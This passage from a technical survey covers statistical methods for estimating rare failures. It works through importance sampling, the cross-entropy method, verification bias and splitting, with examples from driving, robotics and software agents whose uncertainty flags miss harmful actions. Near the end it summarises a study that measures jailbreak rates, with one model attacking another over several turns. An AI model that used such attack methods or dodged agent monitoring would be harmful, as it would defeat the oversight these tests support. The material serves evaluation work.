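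They saw the same thing with a real classifier of online comments, whose error rate was 31% where it was least confident and 2% where it was most confident. Out of 2,000 labels, the ideal division gave 703 to the least confident fifth. The literal rule gave it 1,506, which left fewer for the confident groups, where an agent's misses would be. Morikawa and colleagues propose randomly drawing a plausible standard deviation for each group instead of relying on a single estimate. In the simulations, this method's mean squared error stayed within about 15% of the ideal. They also recommend a minimum number of labels for every group.

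Ashouritaklimi and colleagues use a surrogate in another way. They have it predict the loss on every case in the pool, which gives an average with no sampling error, and use the labels to estimate how far off the predictions are. The weights then multiply only the part of each loss that the surrogate failed to predict. When the predictions are good, that part is small, so a large weight adds less error. Bad predictions leave the estimate unbiased but can make it less precise, so the method lets the tester scale the correction down. With 500 labels, it matched or beat random labelling on all six of their datasets, including the two where standard active testing had done worse than random labelling.

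Most of these gains are tens of percent, while skewed sampling gained a factor of ten or more for record matching. The variance formulas explain much of the difference. When errors are common, random labelling finds plenty of them, so skewed sampling can save few labels. Kim and colleagues tested language models that failed rarely and on a small subset of inputs, and needed up to 156 times fewer runs than random testing.

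### Checking only the flagged cases

People who run an agent often already have labels for flagged actions, because someone reviews each one. Unflagged actions go ahead, and nobody reviews them unless damage comes to light. Estimating a miss rate from these records introduces what medical researchers call *verification bias*, which arises when doctors give the definitive test, such as a biopsy, mainly to patients with abnormal screening results.

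Cronin and Vickers (2008), in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, give an example that applies directly to uncertainty signals. A scan is abnormal for 100 of 500 patients. Biopsies of 75 of these patients find cancer in 50. Biopsies of 40 of the 400 patients with normal scans find cancer in 5. Among the patients with a biopsy, the scan missed 5 of 55 cancers, a miss rate of 9%.

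The standard correction, from Colin Begg and Robert Greenes, assumes that biopsied patients are typical of everyone with the same scan result. Each biopsied patient with an abnormal scan then represents 100/75 = 1.33 patients, and each one with a normal scan represents 400/40 = 10. This gives an estimated 67 detected cancers and 50 missed ones, for a miss rate of 43%. These factors act as importance weights, and the doctors' choices about whom to biopsy determine the proposal distribution. If doctors biopsied nobody with a normal scan, no weighting could recover the missed cancers.

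The assumption often fails in records that nobody designed as a test. Doctors may order a biopsy for a patient with a normal scan because of other symptoms, and engineers may investigate an unflagged action because something already broke. Those cases are worse than typical unflagged cases, so multiplying them by ten exaggerates the miss rate. Choosing unflagged cases at random removes the problem, because the tester then knows each case's chance of selection. The bias is easy to overlook. *Bayesian Methods for Medical Test Accuracy* cites a review that found it in 54% of 112 studies in major medical journals.

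Even a valid correction is unreliable when the checks find few misses. If the 40 biopsies after normal scans had found two cancers instead of five, the corrected miss rate would have been 23%. It would have been 13% with one cancer and zero with none. Cronin and Vickers cite a study of a cervical cancer test that reported 100% sensitivity after correction, or a miss rate of zero. The study had found no false negatives, and a single one would have raised the miss rate to 30%.

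Checking more cases doesn't help if they are the wrong cases. In simulations of 5,000 patients, Cronin and Vickers estimated how well a test ranks sick patients above healthy ones, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and the true value was 0.75. When 60% of patients had the definitive test under a realistic pattern, 95% of the corrected estimates fell between 0.71 and 0.79. When the same number had the definitive test but almost none of them had low results on the test being evaluated, the range was 0.55 to 0.82.

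For the 115 biopsies in the example, Marchant and Rubinstein's proposal would give about 80 to patients with normal scans, twice as many as those patients actually received. Doctors have good reason not to do this, since a biopsy can hurt a healthy patient. A tester who replays an agent's unflagged actions in a sandbox doesn't have this constraint, but has to find much rarer events. If one action in 100,000 is a miss, 10,000 uniformly random checks have a 90% chance of finding none, and the corrected miss rate would then be zero. The tester can instead check riskier-looking actions more often, as long as every unflagged action has a known, nonzero chance of being selected.

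## Adaptive importance sampling in vehicle and robot validation

The methods in the previous section choose among recorded cases and need an early idea of which ones are risky. Engineers who test cars and robots usually generate cases in a simulator from settings such as speeds, gaps and wind gusts, and often don't know which combinations cause a failure. *Adaptive importance sampling* starts with a proposal that produces few or no failures. The tester runs a batch of cases, uses the results to improve the proposal, and repeats.

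Most of this work estimates the probability of a single kind of event, such as a crash. For an agent, that probability corresponds to either m or e, but calculating a miss rate requires both.

### The cross-entropy method

Reuven Rubinstein introduced the *cross-entropy method* in the 1990s, and most of the work in this section builds on it. It needs a score that shows how close each run came to failure. For a car, this could be the shortest time to collision at any point in the run. The tester also picks a family of proposals with adjustable parameters, such as normal distributions with different means. The search then goes as follows:

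1. Draw a batch of cases from the current proposal, which is usually the reference distribution at the start, and run them.
2. Sort the runs by score and keep the worst, say the worst 10%. The mildest run kept sets a temporary threshold for failure.
3. Give each kept case its importance weight p(x)/q(x), where q is the proposal that produced it.
4. Refit the proposal by choosing the parameters that make the weighted cases most probable. For the mean of a normal distribution, this is the weighted average of the kept cases.
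5. Repeat from step 1 with the new proposal. The temporary threshold gets stricter each time until it reaches the real one, and from then on the tester keeps only real failures.
6. Fix the proposal, draw a fresh set of cases and calculate the usual weighted estimate.

Suppose a drone crashes when a downdraught exceeds 4 units. In real use, vertical wind follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and negative values are harmless updraughts. A crash happens about once in 31,600 flights. The tester doesn't know the limit of 4 but can measure how much height the drone loses, which increases with the downdraught. If the proposals are normal distributions with an adjustable mean and the batches are large, the search takes three rounds:

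| Round | Mean of the proposal | Share of runs kept | Weakest downdraught kept | New mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 10% | 1.28 | 1.75 |
| 2 | 1.75 | 10% | 3.04 | 3.32 |
| 3 | 3.32 | 25% | 4.00 | 4.23 |

Even if the first batch contains no crashes, its worst flights show which way to move the proposal. Under the final proposal, 59% of flights crash, and about 450 flights are enough to estimate the crash probability to within 10%. Plain Monte Carlo would need 3.2 million. Finding the final proposal takes another 3,000 flights, in batches of 1,000.

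The weights in step 4 keep the proposal close to the failures that are most likely in real use. Without them, the proposal's mean would shift towards stronger downdraughts with every update. Crashes just past the limit, by far the most common in real use, would then be rare in the tests and carry very large weights.

The method's name comes from the quantity that step 4 minimises. A standard measure of how far a candidate q_θ is from q\*, the ideal proposal for a single probability, is the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

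Σ q\*(x) log(q\*(x)/q_θ(x)).

Only the cross-entropy term, −Σ q\*(x) log q_θ(x), depends on the parameters θ. Since q\* is proportional to f(x)p(x), where f(x) is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise, the tester can estimate this term, up to a constant factor, by averaging −w(x)f(x) log q_θ(x) over a batch. Minimizing this average maximizes the weighted log-likelihood of the failures under q_θ.

To estimate a miss rate, the tester can keep both misses and catches in step 4, multiplying each miss's weight by 1 − r̂ and each catch's weight by r̂, where r̂ is the current estimate of the miss rate.

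Finding a suitable score is harder. The uncertainty signal is a number, so a tester can measure how close a case came to raising a flag. The tester can sometimes grade the damage too, for example by the number of files lost. But whether a folder points to live data is a yes-or-no property, so even many harmless deletions may not help the tester choose which directory to try next.

### From lane changes to whole driving systems

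Zhao, Lam and colleagues (2016), in *Accelerated Evaluation of Automated Vehicles Safety in Lane Change Scenarios*, applied the method to situations where another driver cuts in front of the car under test. Their data came from 403,581 lane changes that instrumented cars had recorded on public roads around Ann Arbor, Michigan. They used the 173,692 in which the gap was closing to build a reference distribution over the speed of the car cutting in, the gap, and the time to collision. The car under test was simulated and had cruise control and emergency braking.

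For conflicts, which Zhao and colleagues defined as coming too close to the other car, the search skewed the proposal mainly towards shorter gaps. For crashes, it skewed the proposal mainly towards shorter times to collision, which determine when the emergency brake comes on. A proposal that suits one kind of failure may therefore work badly for another, even in the same three-variable model.

They report a speed-up of 2,000 to 20,000 times, but that figure compares miles driven. Estimating the conflict rate took 364 simulated lane changes with the skewed proposal and 5,900 without it, a factor of 16. The gap in miles was much larger, 16.4 against about 45,000, because ordinary driving included 7.64 miles for every relevant lane change and the simulation skipped nearly all of them. Most of the speed-up for conflicts therefore came from leaving out uneventful driving, which a tester can do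 without importance sampling. A tester of software agents could get a similarly large figure by counting hours of use instead of cases someone has to run and label.

A single smooth curve may also fit ordinary driving well but dangerous driving badly, because ordinary cases dominate the fit. *Accelerated Evaluation of Automated Vehicles Using Piecewise Mixture Models* (Huang, Zhao and colleagues, 2017) divided the range of each variable in the same recorded lane changes into pieces and fitted each piece separately. The search could then change both the shape of each piece and its share of the draws.

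This flexibility could lead the final proposal to violate the support condition. If a batch contained no failures in some piece, step 4 would set that piece's share to zero, and no later batch could draw from it. Huang and colleagues avoided this by giving every piece a minimum share, such as 1%.

The estimated crash probability was 7.4 in ten million lane changes. The final estimate took 7,840 simulations on average, compared with 12,320 using single curves. Plain Monte Carlo would have needed a calculated 55 million, about 7,000 times as many. The search for the proposal took another 24,000 simulations, and including them reduces the speed-up over plain Monte Carlo to about 1,700.

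O'Kelly and colleagues tried the method on a much larger problem, in which a complete driving system shared two kilometres of simulated highway with five other cars. They trained neural networks on recorded traffic to imitate human drivers, and used the spread among those networks as the reference distribution of driving styles. Each test case set the cars' starting positions, angles and speeds, along with 404 parameters of the network that drove the other cars, so the search had roughly 500 dimensions.

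Importance weights become unstable in high dimensions. If a proposal shifts each of 500 independent normal variables by only a tenth of a standard deviation, the average squared weight under the proposal is e⁵, or about 148, compared with 1 for no shift. O'Kelly and colleagues therefore allowed only small changes to the 404 network values, which also kept the other cars' driving reasonably human. Under the resulting proposal, the other cars boxed in the car under test, and those behind it drove about 20% faster.

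It produced 2 to 20 times as many dangerous events as plain Monte Carlo, far short of the gains in the lane-change studies. That comparison also excludes the runs used for the search. For a driving system that relied on laser range-finding, the search took 500,000 runs (100 rounds of 5,000), and the estimate took another 100,000. O'Kelly and colleagues report results at four levels of danger. According to the plain Monte Carlo formula, matching their precision would have taken between about 95,000 and 360,000 random runs, fewer than the search alone used.

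The search was more useful when its settings were reused on a camera-based system, whose simulations ran about 15 times slower. It needed only 20 rounds of 1,000 runs there. At the rarest level of danger, 50,000 further runs with importance sampling gave a standard error of 1.8 in 100,000, compared with 4.6 in 100,000 for the same number of random runs. At the most common level, which occurred in about one run in 2,000, the importance-sampling estimate was less precise than the random one.

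The score also affected which failures the search found. O'Kelly and colleagues measured time to collision from the centre of the car, which gives sideswipes a lower value than front or rear collisions. The cases they scored as most dangerous therefore included many sideswipes. Scoring an agent's mistakes by the number of files lost would likewise steer the search towards large deletions, even if losing one small configuration file did more harm.

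### Learning from weaker versions of an agent

The cross-entropy method has little information to guide it when the only result is "failed" or "didn't fail". Uesato and colleagues had this problem with their simulated humanoid, which fell so rarely that fitting a proposal to its own falls would have taken far more episodes than training it. They instead learned from earlier versions of the same agent, which had fallen much more often.

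During training, they recorded each starting position, how far training had progressed, and whether the agent failed. They then trained a neural network on these records to predict the probability of failure, f(x), for the final agent. This required no extra episodes. To estimate the failure probability, they did the following:

1. Draw a starting position x from the reference distribution and accept it with probability √f(x). Keep drawing until one is accepted.
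2. Run the agent from that position and record whether it fails.
3. Repeat until the budget runs out, counting each failure as 1/√f(x) and each success as 0.
4. Average these values and multiply by Z, the average of √f(x) over a large number of draws from the reference distribution.

The procedure draws cases in proportion to p(x)√f(x), so each case has an importance weight of Z/√f(x). The best proposal for a miss rate has the same square root. Steps 1 and 4 need many draws but no episodes, and a prediction takes almost no compute compared with running the agent.

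The predictor can be useful even if it is badly wrong about how often the final agent fails. If it overestimates every probability by a factor of 100, √f(x) and Z are both ten times too large, so the weights don't change. Only the relative risk of different positions matters, and weak agents provide many more examples to learn it from.

The second test system was an agent driving a simulated car on randomly generated tracks, where hitting a wall counted as failure. To find a single failure, Uesato and colleagues drew a set of starting conditions, ran the agent on the one with the highest predicted risk, and repeated until it failed. The speed-ups for finding a failure are medians over five agents:

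| | Driving | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|
| Episodes to find one failure, random testing | 1,000 | 110,000 |
| Episodes to find one failure, with the predictor | 5 | 33 |
| Median speed-up | 198 times | 3,100 times |
| Episodes for an estimate within a factor of three, random testing | 11,000 | 510,000 |
| Episodes for an estimate within a factor of three, with the predictor | 750 | 15,000 |
| Speed-up | 14 times | 34 times |

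The estimates are within a factor of three with 95% confidence. Uesato and colleagues could check this because they had also run 5 million random driving episodes and 20 million random humanoid episodes. Few testers could run that many episodes on a real system, which is the reason to use a predictor.

The gain in time was smaller than the gain in episodes, though still large. Random testing of the humanoid took 77 hours on average to find a fall. Training the predictor took 70 minutes and finding a fall with it took another 6, so the whole process was 61 times faster. Of the 50 versions of the humanoid, the one chosen using the predictor was over three times as robust as the one random testing would have picked.

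This approach assumes that weaker agents fail in ways related to the final agent's failures, and Uesato and colleagues say it is insufficient if the two look nothing alike. They also tried rerunning the starting positions that had caused failures during training. For one humanoid, none of those positions caused a fall any more, although the agent could still fall from others. The predictor did better because it generalised from the old failures to new positions.

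They also describe a safeguard against a bad predictor. The tester splits the runs between random tests and skewed ones, and uses the random estimate if the random tests find several failures. In the worst case, this takes twice as many runs as random testing alone.

The assumption is more doubtful for misses than for falls. A weak agent may mispredict the result of a deletion and report high uncertainty, while a later version makes the same mistake confidently. The weak agent's mistake then counts as a catch, so a predictor trained to recognise misses would learn nothing useful from it. It seems safer to train on all harmful mispredictions and then check whether the final agent's uncertainty signal flags them, which can be done without carrying out the action. Outside testers may not have the earlier versions.

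In *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems*, Moss, Kochenderfer and colleagues (2023) handle yes-or-no results without using weaker agents. They tested a neural network that finds the runway in images from a landing aircraft, and counted each missed runway as a failure. Their method fits a Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts the chance of failure at each approach angle and distance, along with the uncertainty of that prediction. Each round adds three tests: one where the prediction is most uncertain, one near the predicted edge of a failure region, and one inside a predicted failure region.

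For a system that always gives the same result for the same input, Moss and colleagues then calculate the failure probability from the model's predictions over a 500-by-500 grid. This needs very few runs of the real system but loses the guarantee that importance weights provide, so a poor model makes the answer wrong, whereas a poor predictor makes the estimate of Uesato and colleagues imprecise. The grid is practical for two variables but not for the many details that distinguish one software task from another.

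### Proposals that act at each time step

A proposal distribution over starting conditions can't produce a failure that depends on a sequence of later events. A gust may be harmless on its own but cause a crash if it comes just as the aircraft begins to turn. A test with six disturbances at each of 200 time steps has 1,200 dimensions, too many for one simple distribution over whole runs.

The alternative is a proposal that samples the next disturbance x based on the current state s. If d(x|s) is the probability of that disturbance in real use and q(x|s) is its probability under the proposal, the importance weight of a whole run is the product of d(x|s)/q(x|s) over all its steps. The simulator's probabilities of moving from one state to the next appear in both distributions and cancel, so the tester doesn't need to know them.

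Corso, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Approach to Rare Event Estimation*, give the best proposal for a single step when the simulator has no other source of randomness:

q\*(x|s) = d(x|s) × P(failure after x in state s) / P(failure from state s).

Suppose an aircraft has a 0.1% chance of crashing from its current state, and a strong gust, which comes 1% of the time, would raise the chance to 5%. The ideal proposal multiplies the gust's probability by the ratio of the second crash probability to the first, so it draws the gust with probability 0.01 × 0.05/0.001, or 50%. In a state where a gust would not change the chance of a crash, the ratio is 1 and the proposal draws gusts at their usual 1% rate.

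The tester doesn't know these probabilities, but reinforcement learning has well-developed methods for estimating the expected outcome of an action in a given state. Corso and colleagues adapted two of them. One adjusts the proposal directly by making the disturbances in the worst weighted runs more likely, as in the cross-entropy method. The other learns the probability of failure after each disturbance and uses the formula to build the proposal.

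They tested both on a controller that balances a pendulum against random twists over 20 time steps. The pendulum fell, to the left or to the right, in about 2 of every 100,000 runs. With 50,000 runs, plain Monte Carlo was off by 103% of the true probability on average. A version of the cross-entropy method that ignored the pendulum's state was off by 52%, and the direct method with a single proposal by 51%. That single proposal tended to produce falls on only one side, so it missed about half the failures. With two proposals, each could cover one side, and the average error fell to 10%.

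Neither method succeeded in early trials with many disturbances per step. The weight of a long run is a product of many ratios, so a few runs can dominate each update of the proposal. Delecki, Katz and Kochenderfer (2024), in *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals*, changed the update to avoid this. They keep a set of runs and generate a candidate to replace each one. A candidate with a higher weight is more likely to replace the old run, and runs that come close to failure get partial credit. They then fit the new proposal to the runs in the set, counting each run equally.

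They compared the methods on four systems, with 50,000 runs per estimate and ten repetitions. The table gives the average error as a percentage of the true failure probability:

| System | Time steps | Disturbances per step | Plain Monte Carlo | Cross-entropy | Direct reinforcement learning | Delecki and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 20 | 1 | 81% | 53% | 47% | 6% |
| Car approaching a pedestrian crossing | 100 | 5 | 28% | 22% | 41% | 9% |
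| Aircraft collision avoidance | 40 | 1 | 54% | 26% | 91% | 18% |
| F-16 ground collision avoidance | 200 | 6 | 74% | 113% | 94% | 9% |

On the F-16, both older methods did worse than random testing. The aircraft starts in a rolled dive and has to level its wings before it can pull up. The successful proposal increased the error in the measured roll angle just before the pull-up, which delayed the maneuver and caused more crashes. A cross-entropy proposal that ignores the aircraft's state can't time errors this way, so it spreads its disturbances over the whole flight.

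All four systems failed between 2 and 7 times in 100,000 runs, often enough for 10 million random runs to provide the true values. A miss may be much rarer, and the comparison doesn't show how the errors grow as the probability falls.

Almost every moment of a drive is uneventful, so ordinary reinforcement learning spends most of its data on states that have no bearing on a crash. In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (2023), Feng, Sun and colleagues trained the surrounding vehicles in a simulation to challenge the car under test, and removed states that were not critical to safety from the training data. They kept moments such as another driver running a red light, according to Mcity, the University of Michigan's vehicle research centre.

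Changing the surrounding vehicles' behavior only at these moments can also make extreme weights much less likely. At every other step, the vehicles behave as they would in real traffic, so the step contributes a factor of 1 to the drive's weight. A drive of several thousand steps may then have only a handful of factors that differ from 1.

Feng and colleagues report that their environment made testing 1,000 to 100,000 times more efficient without biasing the results. They also used it with a real automated vehicle on highway and urban test tracks, to which augmented reality added simulated traffic.

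For software agents, the uneventful steps would be those that read files or run calculations without changing anything. A tester could leave these steps as they occur in normal use and skew only the situations just before an action that might be hard to undo. As with self-normalised weights, the unskewed steps stay in the run, because they affect what the agent predicts later.

### Sampling perception errors

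In most of these tests, the proposal changes the outside world. It can also change a system's mistakes about the world, which are closer to an agent's mispredictions. *Testing Rare Downstream Safety Violations via Upstream Adaptive Sampling* (Innes and Ramamoorthy, 2022) does this for a car that brakes when its camera detects an obstacle. The car is following another at 70 km/h when the front car stops, and it crashes if its detector misses the front car for too long.

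The detector couldn't simply be run in the simulator, because it was trained on real photographs and simulated images look different. A *perception error model* takes its place. This model estimates the probability that the detector would detect an obstacle, given the obstacle's type, position, orientation and degree of concealment. It was fitted to the detector's results on 37,498 obstacles in real traffic images. At each moment, the simulation uses this probability to decide at random whether the car detects the vehicle ahead.

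One missed detection rarely matters, since the next image arrives a fraction of a second later. Innes and Ramamoorthy give the example of a detector that is right 99% of the time and takes 20 images a second. If the misses are independent, the chance of missing an obstacle for a full second is 0.01²⁰, or one in 10⁴⁰.

Their proposal distribution lowers the chance of detection according to the distance between the cars. After ten rounds of 100 simulations, it left detection nearly unchanged at safe distances and gradually reduced it as the cars approached the point where failing to brake would cause a crash. Of 100 further simulations, 52 ended in a crash, compared with none of 10,000 plain Monte Carlo simulations. The estimated crash probability was 5 × 10⁻¹⁵, with a standard error of 3.8 × 10⁻¹⁵.

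A cruder proposal, which gave the detector a 50% chance of missing the car at every moment, caused 77 crashes in 100 simulations. But most of its misses came at distances where they did not affect the outcome, and these extra misses made the runs extremely unlikely under the error model. Its estimate was 2.6 in 10⁴⁸, a factor of about 10³³ below the other proposal's. With 1,000 simulations, the estimate rose by a factor of nearly 20,000 but was still far too low. The cruder proposal produced a higher share of crashes but a worse estimate, so the share of crashes is not a reliable way to choose between proposals.

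Even the better estimate applies only to the error model. Innes and Ramamoorthy assume that the model's probabilities are well calibrated and acknowledge that it leaves out weather, time of day and road reflections. These omissions matter a great deal when a failure requires many mistakes in a row. Suppose one trip in 10,000 has glare that lowers the detection rate to 50% throughout. The chance of 20 misses in a row over all trips is about one in 10 billion rather than one in 10⁴⁰, because the same glare affects every image.

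A tester could build a similar error model for an agent that predicts the effects of its actions. The model would use records of past predictions and their outcomes to estimate how often the agent makes errors such as overlooking a link to live data or mistaking a working database for a backup. A simulation could insert these errors into realistic tasks more often than they occur in real use, to find which ones lead to harm.

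To measure a miss rate, the error model would also have to reproduce the uncertainty signal that comes with each error. Suppose the agent overlooks two kinds of link equally often, and flags 90% of its errors on one kind and 10% on the other. If only the second kind leads to live data, the true miss rate is 90%. But the agent flags half of these errors overall, so a simulation that draws the error and the flag independently would put the miss rate at 50%. Importance weights can't correct this, because the mistake is in the reference distribution.

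## Splitting: reaching rare failures through intermediate levels

Importance sampling needs a proposal whose probabilities the tester can calculate, and its weights become unstable when a run contains hundreds of random events. *Splitting* avoids both problems. The tester defines a series of milder events leading up to the failure, each fairly common among the runs that reached the previous one, and multiplies their conditional probabilities to estimate the probability of failure. *Steering Diffusion Models to Rare Events with Sequential Monte Carlo* (2026) traces the idea to Kahn and Harris's 1951 paper.

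Like the cross-entropy method, splitting needs a score for how close each run came to failure, here called a *severity score*. The tester then does the following:

1. Draw N cases from the reference distribution, run them and score them.
2. Keep the worst tenth. The mildest score among them becomes the first level.
3. Generate new runs from the kept ones until there are N again, all at or beyond that level.
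4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, with a stricter level each time, until at least a tenth of the runs are real failures.
5. Multiply together 0.1 for each completed level and the share of failures in the last batch.

Suppose N is 1,000, the tester completes five levels, and 300 runs in the last batch fail. The estimated failure probability is 0.1⁵ × 0.3, or 3 in a million. This takes six batches, or at most 6,000 runs. The same number of random runs would have a 98% chance of containing no failures.

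If the runs in each batch were independent, a step with probability c would add (1 − c)/(Nc) to the squared relative error. The five levels would add 0.009 each and the last step 0.002, for a relative error of about 22%. Plain Monte Carlo would need 7 million runs to match it. For a failure ten times rarer, splitting needs one more batch and the error rises only to 24%, while plain Monte Carlo needs ten times as many runs. Splitting's actual error is larger than this formula gives, because runs generated from the same ancestor resemble one another.

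### How the new runs are generated

One way to do step 3 is to copy a kept run up to the moment it reached the level, then continue it with fresh random events. *Sequential Monte Carlo for Resilient Networks* (2026) calls this *fixed-level splitting* if the tester sets the levels in advance and *adaptive multilevel splitting* if they come from the sorted scores. The simulator has to save its complete state at the moment of copying, which for a software agent means the files, the running programs and everything the agent has read so far.

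Restarting a run doesn't help if nothing random happens afterwards. In the drone example from the previous section, a single downdraught determines the whole flight. *Subset simulation*, which Siu-Kui Au and James Beck introduced in 2001, handles such cases by altering the settings themselves with a *Markov chain*, a sequence in which each case is a random modification of the last.

The first level in the drone example is a downdraught of 1.28, which one flight in ten exceeds. Suppose one of the kept flights had a downdraught of 1.6, and the tester tries a small random change:

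- **A change to 1.1** falls below the level, so the tester rejects it and counts the flight at 1.6 again.
- **A change to 1.4** stays beyond the level and is more common in real use, so the tester accepts it.
- **A change to 1.9** also stays beyond the level but is only 59% as common as 1.6, so the tester accepts it 59% of the time.

After enough such steps, the flights occur in the same proportions as they would in real use among all flights beyond 1.28. Every flight therefore counts equally, and the tester needs no proposal density or importance weights. The tester needs only the relative probability of two cases under the reference distribution, so that distribution can be known only up to a constant factor. Restarting requires even less, because the simulator draws its random events as usual.

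Small changes leave the new cases close to their ancestors, while large changes put most of them below the level. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) notes that efficiency depends on how the changes are made, and uses local gradients to choose them.

Splitting sometimes needs more simulations than other methods. The drone's later levels are at 2.33, 3.09 and 3.72, and 32% of the flights beyond 3.72 crash. Splitting would need about 19,000 flights to reach a relative error of 10%, even if the flights were independent, compared with about 3,450 for the cross-entropy method. Splitting is more attractive when no simple proposal resembles the failures.

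### Splitting and importance sampling on traffic rules

Innes and Ramamoorthy (2024), in *Adaptive Splitting of Reusable Temporal Monitors for Rare Traffic Violations*, compared splitting with the kind of learned proposal that had worked in their braking study. In their simulation, a car has four seconds to change lanes around an obstacle while two other cars move into its path. The only randomness comes from errors in the car's laser-based detector.

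A monitoring program checks four traffic rules, each written as a formula, every tenth of a second. Each formula yields a margin, such as the actual gap to the car in front minus the required gap, which turns negative when the car breaks the rule. The score of an unfinished run is its smallest margin so far. The program stores these scores, so it can find when a run first crossed a level without recalculating the whole run.

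Innes and Ramamoorthy started with 250 runs. Instead of keeping only the worst tenth, they discarded the safest tenth at each stage and replaced those runs with restarts of the others, so each stage multiplied the estimate by 0.9. The table gives average estimates over five repetitions:

| Rule | 100,000 random runs | Splitting | Learned importance sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep a safe distance | 9.1 × 10⁻³ | 8.8 × 10⁻³ | 7.1 × 10⁻⁶ |
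| Don't brake unnecessarily | 2.0 × 10⁻³ | 1.5 × 10⁻³ | 7.6 × 10⁻²² |
| Don't hold up traffic | 3.6 × 10⁻³ | 4.7 × 10⁻³ | 4.4 × 10⁻¹⁸ |
| Don't drive faster than traffic on the left | 4.8 × 10⁻⁵ | 3.5 × 10⁻⁴ | 0 |

Importance sampling failed on every rule. On the third, later rounds of learning produced more violations but a lower estimate, probably because the proposal had concentrated on a small set of very unlikely violations. Splitting gave estimates close to the comparison values on the first three rules. On the rarest rule, its estimate was about seven times the comparison value, which is rough because it is based on about five violations.

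The results don't show that splitting saved any runs compared with random testing. Reaching the probability for the third rule takes about 50 stages, or about 1,500 runs including partial ones. An estimate from that many random runs would have a standard error of about 1.5 in 1,000, less than half the spread of 3.4 in 1,000 reported for splitting. Innes and Ramamoorthy acknowledge that the number of runs is hard to compare across methods. Splitting should have a larger advantage when failures are rarer, but it did worst on the rule with the rarest failures.

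### A severity score for misses

A score for estimating m has to track real harm and a quiet uncertainty signal together. Suppose the tester grades unpredicted damage from 0 to 1 and counts 0.5 or more as harm, and the system raises a flag when the signal passes 0.5. The tester can then use the smaller of two margins, the damage minus 0.5 and 0.5 minus the signal:

| Case | Damage | Signal | Harm margin | Margin below the flag | Score |
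|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large, messy deletion | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.4 | −0.3 | −0.3 |
| Minor damage, no flag | 0.4 | 0.3 | −0.1 | 0.2 | −0.1 |
| Deletion through a pointer | 0.7 | 0.04 | 0.2 | 0.46 | 0.2 |

Only the third case is a miss, and only its score is positive. Adding the margins instead would give the first two cases a score of 0.1 each, because severe damage would offset a strong uncertainty signal. The traffic-rule formulas also take the smaller margin when two conditions must both hold.

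The two margins need comparable scales, or one of them will determine nearly every score. In a run with several actions, the tester should score each action separately and take the highest result. Combining the damage from one action with the quiet signal from another would produce a miss that never happened.

The miss rate r can be easier to estimate than m. If the tester sets the levels by damage alone, the final batch approximates a random sample of harmful mispredictions, and the share that raised no flag estimates r. The tester doesn't need to know the tiny probability of reaching that batch. If almost all of them raised a flag, the tester can add levels that lower the uncertainty signal while keeping the mispredictions harmful.

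The final batch still contains many near-copies. With a miss rate of 0.1, a thousand independent harmful mispredictions would give a standard error of about 1 percentage point, but a thousand that carry only as much information as 100 independent ones would give 3 points.

### Failures that give no warning

Splitting works only if the score starts to rise before the failure. A yes-or-no property, such as whether a directory contains a pointer to live data, is therefore a problem, as it is for the cross-entropy method. If none of the first 1,000 directories contains such a pointer, every case has the same damage score and there is no worst tenth to keep. The agent's confidence doesn't help either, because it is the same with or without a pointer. Innes and Ramamoorthy had the same problem, known as *extinction*, when all their runs had identical scores and they could not replace any. On their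 rarest rule, this happened unacceptably often when they discarded too few or too many runs at a time.

A score can also lead the search to the wrong failures. Suppose misses in large, messy deletions occur once in a million tasks and build up gradually, while misses in tidy directories occur nine times in a million and without warning. With 1,000 runs per level, the search follows the messy deletions and usually gives an estimate near 1 in a million, although the true rate is 10 in a million. In about one repetition out of 110, the first batch includes a miss in a tidy directory. That run survives every level, and its copies raise the estimate to about 1 in 1,000. The average over many repetitions is right, but a tester who repeats the test four times will probably get four similar estimates, all ten times too low.

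A tester may find an earlier warning in the circumstances that make the mistake likely. For the deletion, these could include the number of links in the directory and how many the agent has left unchecked. But to choose them, the tester needs some idea of how the agent goes wrong.

### Learning the score from known failures

Some recent methods for language models choose the levels or the score from data. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) adaptively sets increasingly severe levels over prompts and responses. *SCARCE* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) learns the score. A neural network turns each case into a list of numbers, and a formula called a ruler measures how close that list is to the lists for known failures. *SCARCE* otherwise uses ordinary subset simulation.

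The first test of SCARCE measured how often small changes to an image of a handwritten digit cause a classifier to misread it. Averaged over 100 images, the true probability was 0.40%. SCARCE's five best rulers all gave almost exactly that, while conventional subset simulation gave 0.96%. However, the failures were not very rare, and SCARCE used at least 660,000 classifier queries per image, compared with a million random queries per image to get the true values.

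The second test concerned *jailbreaks*, prompts that get a language model to produce content it should refuse. One model wrote attacks on another over up to 20 turns, and a third judged the answers. Wang and colleagues took the score from the judge's internal activations, using the direction in which the activations varied most. Over five attack turns, the estimates differed from the reference values by 2.6% on average, but the reference values were uncertain by about 28%, so the real accuracy is unknown. Between 5% and 25% of attacks succeeded. The jailbreaks were rare only because Wang and colleagues multiplied that rate by an assumed share of attackers among users, down to one in 1,000.

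The choice of ruler mattered a lot. One ruler that had done well on the digits gave estimates that were off by 57% on jailbreaks. Even with 500,000 samples instead of 20,000, its estimates were still only about 0.7 times the reference.

SCARCE also needs labelled failures from the distribution it is measuring. On jailbreaks, the levels lead to a region of high scores. This region contains some harmless cases and leaves out some real failures. Suppose one case in 10,000 falls in the region, 80% of those cases are real failures, and the region contains half of all failures. The corrected probability is 0.0001 × 0.8/0.5, or 1.6 in 10,000. When Wang and colleagues applied a correction from one style of attack to another, the estimate was about 42% too low. Recalculating the correction with labels from the new style reduced the error to 3%. A tester looking for misses may have few labelled examples,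 and can't count kinds of miss that nobody has found.

Wang and colleagues also prove that if the estimate for each level is not too high on average, the running estimate has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20 times the true value. The result does not cover underestimates, which are the more dangerous error for a miss rate.

### Splitting unfinished answers

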